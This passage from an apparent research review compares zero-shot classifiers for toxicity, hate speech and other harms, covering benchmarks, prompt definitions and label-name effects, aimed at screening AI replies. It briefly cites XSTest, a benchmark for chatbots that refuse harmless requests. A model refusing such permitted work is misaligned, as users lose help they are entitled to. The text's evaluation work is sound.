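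In one of the seven reversals, "Oh nice find, that's been bugging the crap out of me" has a negative gold label, but the median participant found it positive. In another, "I have no idea either, I just trust the spray guys" has a positive gold label, but the median answer was negative. A classifier that calls this second sentence negative is marked wrong, even though it agrees with most developers in the survey. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the raters chose positive because their emotion guidelines list trust under love.

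Individual participants matched the gold labels 49% of the time on average, while the participants' median label matched 62.5% of the time. So participants disagreed with each other, and as a group they also differed from the gold labels. These percentages don't carry over directly to the full datasets, because Herrmann and colleagues drew equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative statements, and participants often called a statement neutral when its gold label was positive or negative.

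The same method would have answered many of the questions the error analysis leaves open. Separate answers from several developers would have shown which of the 41 subjective items they actually disagreed on, and which they agreed on, either for or against the gold label. Relabelling all 68 items should have taken each person about a quarter of an hour, since Herrmann and colleagues told their participants to expect 10 to 20 minutes for a survey with 100 statements.

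## Benchmarks on toxic and offensive language

Toxic language is closer to what a harm screen must detect than the positive and negative sentiment in the software study. Sentiment is not a harm, so that study gives only limited evidence of how a harm screen would perform. Researchers have spent about ten years labelling online comments for insults, threats, obscenity and hate speech, and a zero-shot model can classify the same comments without being trained on those labels.

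The broadest test is the BTZSC benchmark, which Aarab presented in March 2026. It compares 38 models on 22 English datasets, using the same texts and label wordings for every model. Seven of the datasets deal with toxic or offensive language.

### Averages across all 22 datasets

| Family | Best model | Average macro-F1 | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerankers | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.72 | Steady gains; the 0.6-billion-parameter version scores 0.61 |
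| Generative | Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) | 0.67 | Poor at 1 billion or below, then a steep rise between 3 and 8 billion |
| Embedding-based | GTE-large | 0.62 | Little gain beyond a few hundred million |
| Entailment-based | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.60 | Large versions beat base versions by 3.5 points on average |

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Size matters less than the table suggests, since two generative models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.43. The entailment-based models are much smaller than the best rerankers and generative models. Aarab concludes that the entailment-based family has reached a plateau, but the benchmark included none with more than 406 million parameters.

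The generative classifiers are probably better than their second place implies. Aarab was interested in fast, cheap models and tested none above 12 billion parameters, and Mistral-Nemo dates from 2024. The generative models also had to answer with the letter of an option, the shortcut that lowered accuracy in Cook and Song's experiments. Laurer and colleagues had written the label wordings for entailment models, and Alfayez and Binkhonain found with sentiment that a wording that suits one model can suit another poorly.

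### The seven toxicity datasets

Four of the seven datasets contain comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Three of these have a narrow label (insult, obscene or threat), and the fourth has a broad "toxic" label that covers all three and more. The other three datasets come from Social Bias Frames, a collection of short posts about social groups. Their labels cover offensiveness, the writer's intent (for example, to offend), and "sex", which Aarab describes as sexism or gender-based bias.

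The table gives macro-F1 for the best model of each family. The last row is the plain average of the seven scores.

| Label | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Mistral-Nemo (generative) | GTE-large (embedding) | DeBERTa-v3-large (entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Obscene | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Insult | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Threat | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
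| Offensive | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Intent | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Sex | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The generative model does best on these datasets, beating the reranker on five of the seven. The four models perform about equally on the broad "toxic" label but differ widely on threats. Aarab recommends embedding models as the best compromise between accuracy and speed, which is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole but would be poor advice for someone screening for threats or offensive posts. On offensive posts, the embedding model GTE-large had a recall of 0.50 averaged over the two classes, no better than random guessing.

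The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison, because Aarab tested a generative model, a reranker and an embedding model from this family, each with about 8 billion parameters. Their average scores on the seven toxicity sets are 0.77, 0.76 and 0.38, respectively. The embedding model did worse than BERT without any training in matching texts to labels, which was mostly guessing and averages 0.50. Yet the same embedding model had the highest score of all 38 models on a set of bank customers' queries with 77 possible labels.

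A likely explanation is that the 77 banking labels describe different subjects, while a harm label and its negation describe the same one. If an embedding model places "toxic" and "not toxic" close together, a comment will be about equally similar to both. On insults, Qwen3's embedding model gave nearly all comments the same label. Its similarity scores might still rank insults above harmless comments, in which case a fitted cut-off would recover much of the lost performance. F1 scores don't show whether they do, and fitting the cut-off would require labelled comments.

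### Precision and recall on a rare harm

Aarab reports precision and recall averaged over the two classes. When a harm is rare, these averages make a screen look better than it is, but readers can work back from them to a rough figure for the harm itself.

Threats make up roughly 5% of the dataset. This estimate comes from two models that called nearly every comment a threat and had accuracies of 8% and 9%. A model that does this will be right about as often as threats occur. The estimate is lower than the accuracies because it allows for the few comments the models left unflagged.

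Macro precision is the average of the precision for threats and the precision for non-threats. If a classifier misses few threats, almost everything it leaves unflagged is harmless, so the second of these is close to 1. Then

$$P_{\text{threat}}\approx 2\,P_{\text{macro}}-1$$

| Model | Macro recall | Macro precision | Estimated share of threat flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.93 | 0.77 | 54% |
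| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 16% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.77 | 0.55 | 10% |
| GTE-large | 0.72 | 0.54 | 8% |

A macro precision of 0.58 means that about five of every six flags are wrong, which is worse than it sounds. On the broad "toxic" label, all four models have a macro precision between 0.83 and 0.86 and a macro recall between 0.82 and 0.86.

Most of the reranker's drop from 0.86 on "toxic" to 0.58 on "threat" comes from the rarity of threats, so the drop does not show that narrow labels are harder to apply than broad ones. The reranker's figures on "threat", including an accuracy of 0.78, imply that it caught nearly all the threats and wrongly flagged about 23% of the other comments. If half the comments had been threats, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 81%.

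The smaller models also apply the label "threat" far too broadly. GTE-large wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless comments as threats, and DeBERTa a little under half. Perhaps they respond to hostility in general, which would matter less for a label as broad as "toxic".

Aarab notes that rerankers keep their recall high on toxicity, which is desirable in a safety filter. That is true if people can review all the flags. Even Mistral-Nemo caught about 90% of threats but wrongly flagged about 4% of other comments. At those rates, only about 2% of its flags would be correct if threats were as rare as one comment in 1,000.

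### The same label on a different dataset

To check that the results didn't depend on the choice of datasets, Aarab ran the same models on eight classification tasks from MTEB, an older benchmark for embedding models. The models ranked similarly overall on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But their order on one of the eight tasks, ToxicConversations, was very different from their order on the Wikipedia comments.

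| Model | Wikipedia comments, "toxic" | ToxicConversations |
|---|---|---|
| GTE-large (embedding) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (entailment) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B (generative) | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-Nemo (generative) | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Mistral-Nemo's score fell from close to the best to worse than random guessing. Its precision and recall suggest that it put about nine in ten comments in the same class, although the two classes are equally large. The averages don't show which class that was, so Mistral-Nemo applied either a much narrower or a much broader definition of toxicity than the people who labelled this dataset.

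This looks more like an annotation convention than rater disagreement. If people had split over these comments, GTE-large couldn't have reached 0.81 without training on them. The labels follow some pattern that an embedding model matches by default and the generative models do not. A more precise definition or a different cut-off might close the gap. In practice, though, no one could have predicted the gap from Mistral-Nemo's good result on Wikipedia comments.

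### What the low emotion scores mean

Emotion is the hardest of the benchmark's four types of task. No model averages more than 0.51 on it, while the best reaches 0.92 on sentiment. Subjectivity might explain the gap, since people often disagree about what someone else is feeling.

The two emotion datasets have six and 32 classes, while the sentiment datasets have two or three. Random guessing is right about half the time with two equally common classes and about 3% of the time with 32. The number of classes can't fully explain the low emotion scores, though, because the best reranker scored 0.69 on the 77 banking labels and only 0.49 on the six emotions. Some of the emotions also overlap. A happy message to a partner could be "joy" or "love", but the dataset allows only one answer. Annotators may have followed a consistent rule for such cases or chosen differently each time.

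Low scores also occur where there is little room for opinion. In TrueTeacher, one of the BTZSC datasets, models judge whether a summary is factually consistent with a news article. The task has only two classes, yet no model scored above 0.58, and the best reranker scored 0.36. So a low score alone is poor evidence that a task is subjective.

Separating these explanations would require labels from several people for each text, but BTZSC has only one label per text. It also has no fine-tuned classifiers, which the software study used to show how many errors training could remove. Some datasets may also lack the most contested texts. Laurer and colleagues, who compiled the pool from which BTZSC draws, used an automatic tool to remove about 135,000 texts (about 17% of the total) with probable labelling errors or overlapping labels. They also mention removing texts on which annotators disagreed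 as a possible step in preparing a dataset.

### Splitting one definition into several checks

Over-flagging is an old problem for zero-shot classifiers, and one early response was to ask several questions about each text. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) began with a single hypothesis, "That contains hate speech." They used BART, an entailment-based classifier with no training on hate speech, and tested it on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 constructed examples. HateCheck's creators drew on conversations with staff of non-governmental organisations to write 29 kinds of test case, including harmless texts that look hateful.

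With the single hypothesis, the classifier was right on 79.4% of HateCheck examples, ahead of Google Jigsaw's commercial Perspective tool (76.6%) and two BERT models fine-tuned on other hate speech datasets (60.2% and 63.2%). Fine-tuning on labelled data from other datasets therefore does not guarantee a better classifier. However, 68.8% of HateCheck is hateful, so a program that always answered "hate speech" would also have beaten both BERT models.

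BART was right on 98% to 100% of explicit hate, but it also flagged every text that quoted hate speech to condemn it. HateCheck's definition of hate speech requires a protected group, such as women or Muslims, so it excludes abuse aimed at individuals for reasons other than their group and abuse aimed at groups such as professions. BART was right on only 8% of the first kind and 11% of the second. It was given only the phrase "hate speech", without a definition, and evidently applied it to most abuse.

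Goldzycher and Schneider turned the missing parts of the definition into separate hypotheses and combined the answers with rules:

- To check for a target, they tested seven hypotheses of the form "This text is about women." If the text entailed none of them, they changed a verdict of hate speech to "not hate speech".
- For texts with a quotation, they first checked whether the quoted words were hate speech. They then replaced the quotation with "[X]" and tested "This text supports [X]." Only a text that supported a hateful quotation counted as hate speech.
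- To allow for slurs that members of a group use about themselves, they tested "This text is about myself." If the text entailed this, they withdrew the verdict of hate speech.
- To catch comparisons with animals, they looked for a protected group, negative sentiment and an animal such as rats or insects. If all three were present, they changed "not hate speech" to "hate speech".

Let $m(t,h)$ be 1 if the model finds that text $t$ entails hypothesis $h$, and 0 otherwise. For a text without quotations or animals, the verdict is

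$$y=m(t,h_0)\cdot\max_j m(t,g_j)\cdot\bigl(1-m(t,s)\bigr)$$

where $h_0$ is the main hypothesis, the $g_j$ are the protected groups and $s$ is "This text is about myself." All the factors have to be 1 for the text to count as hate speech.

With all four strategies, accuracy on HateCheck rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. The quotation check added the most (4.6 points) and corrected the classification of every condemnation that quoted hate speech. The target check added 3.3 points, and the other two added less than one point each. The filters also made BART miss more hate speech. Accuracy on implicit insults to a group fell from 89% to 76%, partly because such texts may not name the group.

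These strategies came from studying errors on HateCheck, so ETHOS, a dataset of 997 comments from YouTube and Reddit, is a fairer test. The strategies raised accuracy on ETHOS from 69.6% to 79.6%, nearly matching a BERT model fine-tuned on that dataset (80.0%). The quotation check made no difference, and the animal check lowered accuracy slightly. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, a 2023 follow-up on languages with few labelled examples, left out the animal check.

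Nearly all of the gain on ETHOS came from the target check. The HateCheck version, which listed groups, raised accuracy by 5.9 points. Hypotheses that instead named the characteristics ETHOS uses to define hate speech, such as religion and disability, raised it by 9.1. The extra 3.2 points came from giving the classifier a rule that the ETHOS annotators already had.

A developer could split the definition of emotional dependence in the same way. One hypothesis might be that the reply offers the assistant as a source of emotional support, and another that it discourages the user from turning to other people. A third could withdraw the flag if the reply encourages the user to see friends, which would help avoid flagging replies that warn against dependence. However, requiring several checks lowers recall. If each of three checks gave the right answer on 90% of true cases, and their errors were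 independent, only about 73% of true cases would pass all three.

The bigger obstacle is knowing which checks to add. Goldzycher and Schneider found BART's weaknesses because HateCheck's examples are labeled and sorted by type. But HateCheck's creators wrote those examples, so a developer could write a similar small test set for a new harm without waiting for real cases.

### From hostile comments to AI replies

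More recent studies have moved from comments to AI outputs, but they mostly keep the familiar categories. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares a classifier of 0.3 billion parameters with generative models of 7 to 27 billion on harmful prompts and harmful AI responses. It converts any finer judgement by the larger models into the benchmark's two labels, harmful and harmless. *Opir* (2026) describes a similar evaluation for toxicity, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and hate speech. It calls all of its tests zero-shot, even though several of the models, such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, were built specifically to detect unsafe content. Such results help a company choose a filter for known harms, but they give little evidence of how well the filter detects a harm that its training left out.

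Entailment-based classifiers for hate speech don't always avoid the need for labelled posts either. *Arabic Hate Speech Identification and Masking in Social Media using Deep Learning* (2025) tested many candidate labels with three such classifiers to find which gave the best results, and this comparison required labelled posts.

The toxicity datasets in BTZSC also differ from AI replies in ways that probably make them easier to classify. They consist of posts by people, many of which contain words that signal toxicity. The best score for obscenity is 0.91, while the best for the writer's intent is 0.74. A reply that encourages dependence may be polite and affectionate throughout, so a classifier has to judge what the reply encourages, which is closer to judging intent. The Social Bias Frames posts average fewer than 30 tokens and the Wikipedia comments fewer than 100, and the classifier sees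 each one alone. With an AI reply, judging whether "I'm always here" encourages dependence can require seeing what the user has just written.

The categories are also old. The Wikipedia labels date from 2017, and people were writing about what counts as hate speech or a threat long before that. The web text used to train a model probably includes many definitions and examples of these harms. It may also include the public test sets, as Aarab concedes. Much less has been written about chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, so a classifier that does well on toxic comments may do considerably worse on a label for that harm.

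## Experiments that change the wording of the label

A developer who has no labelled examples of a harm can still define it more carefully. If a good enough definition could replace labelled data, a day of writing would save weeks of annotation. Alfayez and Binkhonain's study can't show whether this is possible, because none of its seven sentiment wordings included guidance on how to classify difficult cases.

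*Definitions Matter* (Peskine, Korenčić and colleagues, 2023) tested how well GPT-3 sorted tweets by conspiracy theory when each theory was described by a short noun phrase, a definition written by people, or a definition that the model generated from examples. It found that better definitions produced better labels. GPT-3 is now several generations old. Later studies have measured how much of the gap between a zero-shot classifier and a trained one a definition can close, and whether models use the definition at all.

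### Replacing trained classifiers with a prompt

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Marek Šuppa and Jaroslav Kopčan, November 2026) tested Jev on the tasks from 24 language-technology conference papers. It replaced each paper's model with Jev and kept the paper's test data, label definitions and metric.

Jev is a Typed Decision Model. The user supplies a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. The question can be yes/no, a choice among up to 255 named and defined options, or a position on a scale of two to ten levels. Users don't train the model, though the vendor hasn't disclosed its training data. Typed Decision Models have a lot in common with a generative classifier scored by its token probabilities. When Šuppa and Kopčan read answer probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model,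 it scored a median of only 1.7 points below Clef, a Typed Decision Model that Cloudflare built from it.

Each task had one question, which used the prompt or annotation guidelines from that task's paper and quoted the paper's label definitions word for word. Every question was fixed before any test items were run. Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of the 46 English test sets, counting a score up to half a point lower as a match. On the median test set, it reached 86% of the published score.

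Jev matched 12 of the 46 published methods, and training on labelled data explains most of the pattern. Jev matched all eight methods that had no training on the paper's labels and four of the 38 that did. The overall share is weak evidence about classification tasks in general, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked the 24 papers by hand and chose 15 of them as likely hard cases.

Yes/no tasks are an apparent exception, with five matches out of six, but all five matches are on tasks about factual accuracy, such as whether an answer to a trivia question is correct. The sixth task, LifeTox, is the only one about harm, and Jev fell 18 points short on it. A screen also makes a yes/no decision, but it judges harm, so the five matches are weak evidence that it would work.

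### Refusals, bad advice and hate speech

Jev did well at judging refusals. XSTest is a set of prompts for finding chatbots that refuse harmless requests, such as a question about ways to kill time at an airport. Its labels classify 2,250 replies as complying, refusing or partly refusing. Jev was right on 87.0%, against 80.4% for the paper's method. That method also prompted a language model, so this result doesn't show that a prompt can replace a trained classifier.

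LifeTox contains 3,000 replies to people asking for life advice on Reddit, labelled safe or unsafe. Jev's macro-F1 (×100) was 78.4, while the paper's trained model reached 96.5. In one item labelled unsafe, a user wants to read a local newspaper's sports coverage without paying for a subscription, and the reply suggests copying the text into a Google document. The dataset counts socially inappropriate advice as unsafe along with harmful advice, so a classifier has to agree with the labels about what is inappropriate to score well.

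HateXplain divides 1,193 social media posts into normal, offensive and hateful. Jev scored 55.6 on it, and the paper's method scored 64.0. The gap was larger on two related test sets. Jev scored 58.0 and the paper's method scored 69.0 at separating explicit hate, implicit hate and other posts. Jev scored 41.9 and the paper's method scored 60.0 at sorting implicit hate into six kinds.

One of those six kinds is "Incitement to Violence". Of the 900 test posts, 150 have this gold label, but Jev assigned it to only 85. Even if all 85 were correct, its recall for this class would be only 57% and its F1 0.72. Šuppa and Kopčan explain that the annotators also used the label for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. A post might do that without calling for any violence, so the label's name alone doesn't show that it belongs there.

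This is an annotation convention, and Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls to such conventions. They attributed four to very large label sets, such as one of 737 cyberattack techniques, and one to Jev's rounding of probabilities to two decimals. The other 11 had other or unclear causes. Three rival models (Clef, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft-Decision-1) also fell short on all 17 of the convention test sets they were run on, so these shortfalls aren't unique to Jev.

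### How far to trust the causes

A language model drafted the cause of each of the 34 shortfalls, and one of the two researchers checked the drafts and changed seven. The kappa between the drafts and the final version was 0.67 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.86). Since the researcher started from the drafts, this probably overstates how well two people working separately would agree. Only five of the 18 convention cases have a high confidence rating, and LifeTox has a low one.

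A shortfall could be attributed to conventions if the meaning of the labels depended on the dataset's guidelines, which is true of most carefully annotated datasets. There was also no separate category for rater disagreement. If annotators of a hate speech dataset had guidelines but still disagreed about many posts, the shortfall could easily have been counted under conventions.

A model trained on LifeTox labels reaches 96.5, so those labels must follow some learnable pattern, and random disagreement can't account for Jev's errors. The pattern may be a style of writing more common in unsafe advice, for example, rather than a rule about harm. On HateXplain, no method in the study scored above 70.0, so disagreement could explain more of the errors there.

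One of the five high-confidence cases doesn't quite fit the explanation. The task, TB-Dense, is to say which of two events in a news story happened first, and "vague" is one of the possible answers. Annotators chose a definite order if they were 80% confident that the writer intended it. Jev had trouble with the "vague" class even though its question already included this rule. So either the missing convention was a different one, or Jev failed to apply the rule.

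### Adding the missing sentences

If unstated conventions cause errors, stating them should remove some. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this with 65 sentences, each stating a convention of one dataset. They added these to the original questions and also adjusted Jev's probabilities to the class frequencies in labelled data. Compared with the same adjustment alone, adding the sentences raised scores by 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4).

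They also ran the test in reverse, deleting the sentences from the optimized questions that originally contained them. Those optimized questions had scored much better than the original ones. Deleting the sentences lowered scores by 1.3 points, but the drop was not statistically significant and not clearly different from the effect of deleting the same amount of other text.

The results for the harm datasets are mixed. Adding one sentence raised the score on LifeTox from 82.7 to 86.1, and adding three raised the score on HateXplain from 59.4 to 63.5. Neither of the two sets of sentences tried for the six kinds of implicit hate made a significant difference. The score went from 49.4 to 48.6 with one set and from 46.3 to 48.8 with the other.

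Writing down conventions helps, but it recovers only a small part of what labels can add. The full optimized questions gained 14.4 points, nearly six times as much as the sentences. Deleting the sentences did little harm, probably because the optimized method also used the conventions implicit in labelled examples. A small statistical model fitted on labelled examples turned Jev's answers into labels, and some of the questions also included labelled examples similar to the text being classified.

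Even the 2.5 points depended on labelled data, because a language model had proposed the optimized questions after studying labelled examples that Jev got wrong. The experiment therefore measures how much a convention helps once somebody has found it. The developer who wants to detect emotional dependence is in a somewhat better position, because they are writing the rule themselves and don't have to work out what earlier annotators did. Their difficulty is thinking of the cases the rule needs to cover. For instance, they may not realise that the definition doesn't address role-play until a role-play conversation is flagged.

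### What 500 labels added

Šuppa and Kopčan then gave each method the same 500 labelled training examples on 13 tasks. Eight of these were tasks they had picked because conventions seemed to cause a large gap, and the other five were all the remaining tasks that met a fixed rule. They measured progress as the share of the gap to the paper's method that each step closed:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{prompt-only score}}{\text{paper's score}-\text{prompt-only score}}$$

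On LifeTox, for example, optimized questions raised the score from 78.4 to 93.1, while the paper's method scored 96.5. The optimized questions therefore closed 81% of the gap (14.7 of 18.1 points).

The simplest step was calibration, which keeps the question unchanged and corrects the model's tendency to choose some labels too often or too rarely. It closed a median of 23% of the gap. Optimizing the questions as well raised this to 72%. In each round of optimization, a language model is given the best questions so far and some of the worst errors, and proposes 20 new versions. Jev answers all of them on 400 labelled examples, and a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) is trained to predict the gold label from the answers. After four rounds, the best questions go through a final selection on separate labelled data.

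Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B was the most accurate option and closed 97% of the gap. Šuppa and Kopčan trained it on the same 500 examples with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Fine-tuning much smaller models, such as RoBERTa, usually did about as well as optimizing Jev's questions and closed a median of 59% of the gap. The table gives macro-F1 (×100) on the four harm datasets.

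| Dataset | Jev, prompt only | Jev, calibrated | Jev, optimized questions | Small fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeTox | 78.4 | 82.6 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| HateXplain | 55.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Explicit or implicit hate | 58.0 | 57.7 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 |
| Six kinds of implicit hate | 41.9 | 50.3 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |

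On LifeTox, a small model trained on 500 labels beat the prompted Jev by 16 points. The wins over the paper's method on HateXplain and implicit hate are less certain, because Šuppa and Kopčan had to reconstruct those test sets, and the posts in them may differ from the originals.

The figure of 500 also leaves out the labels used to choose between versions, which bring the total to between 876 and 1,500 per task. The optimized questions' results might be inflated, because the researchers developed the search over several rounds on the eight hand-picked tasks, including their test data. But the five rule-selected tasks also had a median of 72%, so this probably didn't distort the result much.

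The gains were much smaller with fewer labels. On the seven tasks whose questions didn't show Jev any labelled examples, the researchers kept the finished questions and refitted only the logistic regression. The median gap closed was 57% with 400 labels, 10% with 100, and slightly below zero with 50. For a rare harm, even 500 randomly chosen replies might include no positive examples.

Šuppa and Kopčan found no way to predict which tasks need labels. Jev matched the published method on some tasks whose definitions referred to annotation guidelines and failed on many whose definitions looked self-explanatory.

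### Does the classifier use the definition?

A better definition might also achieve little because the model may be answering from the label's name. Political scientists have studied this closely because they rely on codebooks, documents that define each category and list its exceptions. Different codebooks often define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". One large US dataset counts rallies supporting a person or issue as protests, while another coding scheme explicitly excludes gatherings supporting a person or policy. A model that relies on a general idea of protest from its training text will be wrong about such rallies under one codebook or the other.

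Halterman and Keith wrote out three codebooks in a fixed format, with a definition, clarifications, exceptions and examples for each label. They gave the codebooks to language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found clear limits in how well the models followed them. Training on labelled examples improved performance by up to 55%.

They also point out a risk in showing a classifier one category at a time. A model given only the definition of "assassination" might apply it to a drone strike, because it hasn't been given the codebook's separate category for drone strikes. A screen for a single harm can make the same mistake. If the developer wants to exclude ordinary sympathy from emotional dependence, the definition has to mention sympathy.

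*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test on the same three datasets. It shuffles the codebook so that each definition appears under a different label. If the definition of a riot appears under "assassination", for example, a model that follows the codebook should call a riot an assassination. Mistral-7B rarely did this. It followed the shuffled definition for 11% of reports of US protests and kept the original label for 56%. The figures were 13% and 21% for reports of violence in Pakistan, and 3% and 30% for party manifestos.

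This is a rather artificial test, and on two of the three datasets most answers matched neither the definition nor the original label, so the shuffling may simply have disrupted the model's classification. Mishra and colleagues also measured performance without shuffling, and there the definitions sometimes helped. On the Pakistan reports, the definitions raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.45 to 0.55 and the larger Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.59 to 0.70. They made almost no difference on the protest reports.

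Labelled examples helped more. When the prompt for each Pakistan report included the 20 labelled reports most similar to it, Mistral-7B reached 0.78 without any definitions. Copying the most common label among the similar reports, without using a language model, recovered most of this gain. Randomly chosen examples lowered the scores.

Fine-tuning made models more accurate but no better at following definitions. When the codebook was shuffled, fine-tuning raised agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 points, but it reliably raised agreement with the definitions in only one of six cases, by 2 points. If a company fine-tunes a screen and later revises its policy, the screen may therefore keep applying the old policy.

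### When the name and the definition conflict

Jev and similar models have the same weakness. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, used 1,200 yes/no questions about business decisions, such as whether a record of an AI agent's actions needs human review. Each answer had a name and a definition, and in half the runs they swapped the definitions, so that "no" meant "A human should inspect this run." A model that follows definitions would choose the same definition after the swap and therefore return the other name.

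When the names were "yes" and "no", Jev switched to the other definition in 32.5% of cases, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 71% to 52%, close to chance. It switched in only 2.1% of cases when the names were "0" and "1", and meaningless strings such as "xg6a6" worked as well as the digits. Laya, an open model with the same kind of interface, switched in 77% of cases with "yes" and "no".

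A form on which "no" means yes might confuse a person too. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, avoided this contradiction by comparing meaningful names with neutral letters. They used ordinary tasks such as sentiment, where the names are enough to work out the answer, and an artificial set of customer-support tickets, where they aren't. The names for the tickets were "escalate" and "hold", and only the definition gave the rule for escalating, for example that the customer must have a certain plan and be asking for a refund. The table gives the accuracy of one version of Laya and of Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model.

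| Options | Laya, ordinary tasks | Laya, tickets | Mistral-7B, ordinary tasks | Mistral-7B, tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful name and definition | 84.9% | 74.2% | 83.3% | 72.3% |
| Letter and definition | 79.7% | 89.3% | 79.1% | 87.7% |
| Meaningful name only | 85.6% | 56.9% | 78.5% | 51.0% |

Laya did just as well on the ordinary tasks without any definitions. On the tickets, where the definition was essential, replacing the label names with letters raised accuracy by 15 points for both models. Telling Laya to ignore the names and use the definitions raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

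Changing the label names did not affect another open model, VON, because its software sends only the definitions to the model and uses the names to report the result. When Azizi and colleagues changed Laya's software to do the same, the names no longer affected its results. VON became sensitive to the names when the researchers added them to its input.

These results matter when the name of a harm has an everyday meaning. "Emotional dependence" describes a state of the user, but the developer wants to flag replies that encourage it. If a user writes that the assistant is their only friend and the assistant suggests calling a sister, a classifier that relies on the name might flag the exchange, even though the definition excludes it. Calling the options A and B and putting the whole rule in the definitions may prevent this error. But if the definitions are incomplete, removing the name could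 make the classifier less accurate, because the name supplies some of the missing information. On the ordinary tasks, replacing names with letters lowered scores by about 4 to 5 points.

A developer can check for this problem without labelled data. Azizi and colleagues recommend asking each question twice, once with the usual names and once with neutral ones, and comparing the probabilities. If they differ, the names are influencing the decision. The texts on which the two versions disagree are also good candidates for human review, because disagreement often meant an error. On the tickets, Laya's answer with the usual names was wrong in about 90% of the cases where its two answers differed.

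Models can also mishandle negated questions. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of a yes/no question, the models they tested returned nearly the same probability as without it, so most of the answers that had been correct became wrong. Models with Jev's interface, including VON, failed in this way on more than 96% of questions. It is therefore safer to ask whether a reply encourages dependence than whether it avoids encouraging it.

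### Longer definitions and entailment models

Generative classifiers can at least take a long definition as input. *EpiLens* (Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti, 2026) sorted epidemiology papers by features such as data type and geographical coverage. A language model received a written definition of each category and passages from each paper. On 214 papers that people had labelled, the model did about as well as classifiers trained on those labels.

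Entailment-based classifiers have more trouble, because they learned from pairs of short sentences. In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) advise keeping hypotheses short and reducing the task to a fairly simple yes/no decision, but they note that many tasks are hard to reduce this way.

A long hypothesis is risky because the model may check every part of it against the text. A definition with three conditions and an exception may describe the category accurately without being clearly implied by any single reply. Testing several short hypotheses and combining the answers, as Goldzycher and Schneider do, suits these models better.

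Entailment models can still learn a definition by training on it. Burnham and colleagues trained two of them on political texts with 852 different hypotheses and held back some hypotheses for testing. The two models had their biggest advantage over other models in detecting hate speech, which the researchers attributed to tuning them to the definitions in the hate speech datasets they had collected. However, the training data included other hypotheses on the same subject as the test hypotheses. A developer screening for a new kind of harm would have no related definitions to train on.

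### Policies drafted from web searches

A language model can also help write the definition. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts a policy from a short description of a harm. It searches the web for difficult cases and borderline examples, extracts rules from the results, removes duplicates and contradictions, and sorts the rules into sections. It then looks for gaps and searches again.

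They tested the policies on a public OpenAI dataset covering sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, using two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, as classifiers. The researched policies raised the average F1 from 0.75 to 0.79 with Llama and from 0.81 to 0.83 with Qwen. Six randomly chosen labelled examples, three safe and three unsafe, did worse than the bare definition with both models.

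A second test used advertisements from a company with its own detailed policy. Wu and colleagues replaced one section of that policy at a time and left the rest in place. The table gives F1 scores from a single run of the classifier.

| Type of violation | No section | One-sentence definition | Researched policy | Expert-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
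| Exploitative content | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Offensive content | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Financial claims | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The one-sentence definitions barely helped, while the expert policy did about 15 points better than they did. This is the best evidence here that a thorough written policy can make a large difference without labelled examples in the prompt. The experts had an advantage, since the task was to predict whether an advertisement complied with the company's own policy.

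The researched policies recovered about 40% of the improvement on average, but the share varied widely between categories. For exploitative content, they came within about a point of the experts. For financial claims, they recovered only about a sixth of the improvement, because the company's own rules about compliance language and disclaimers are hard to find on the open web.

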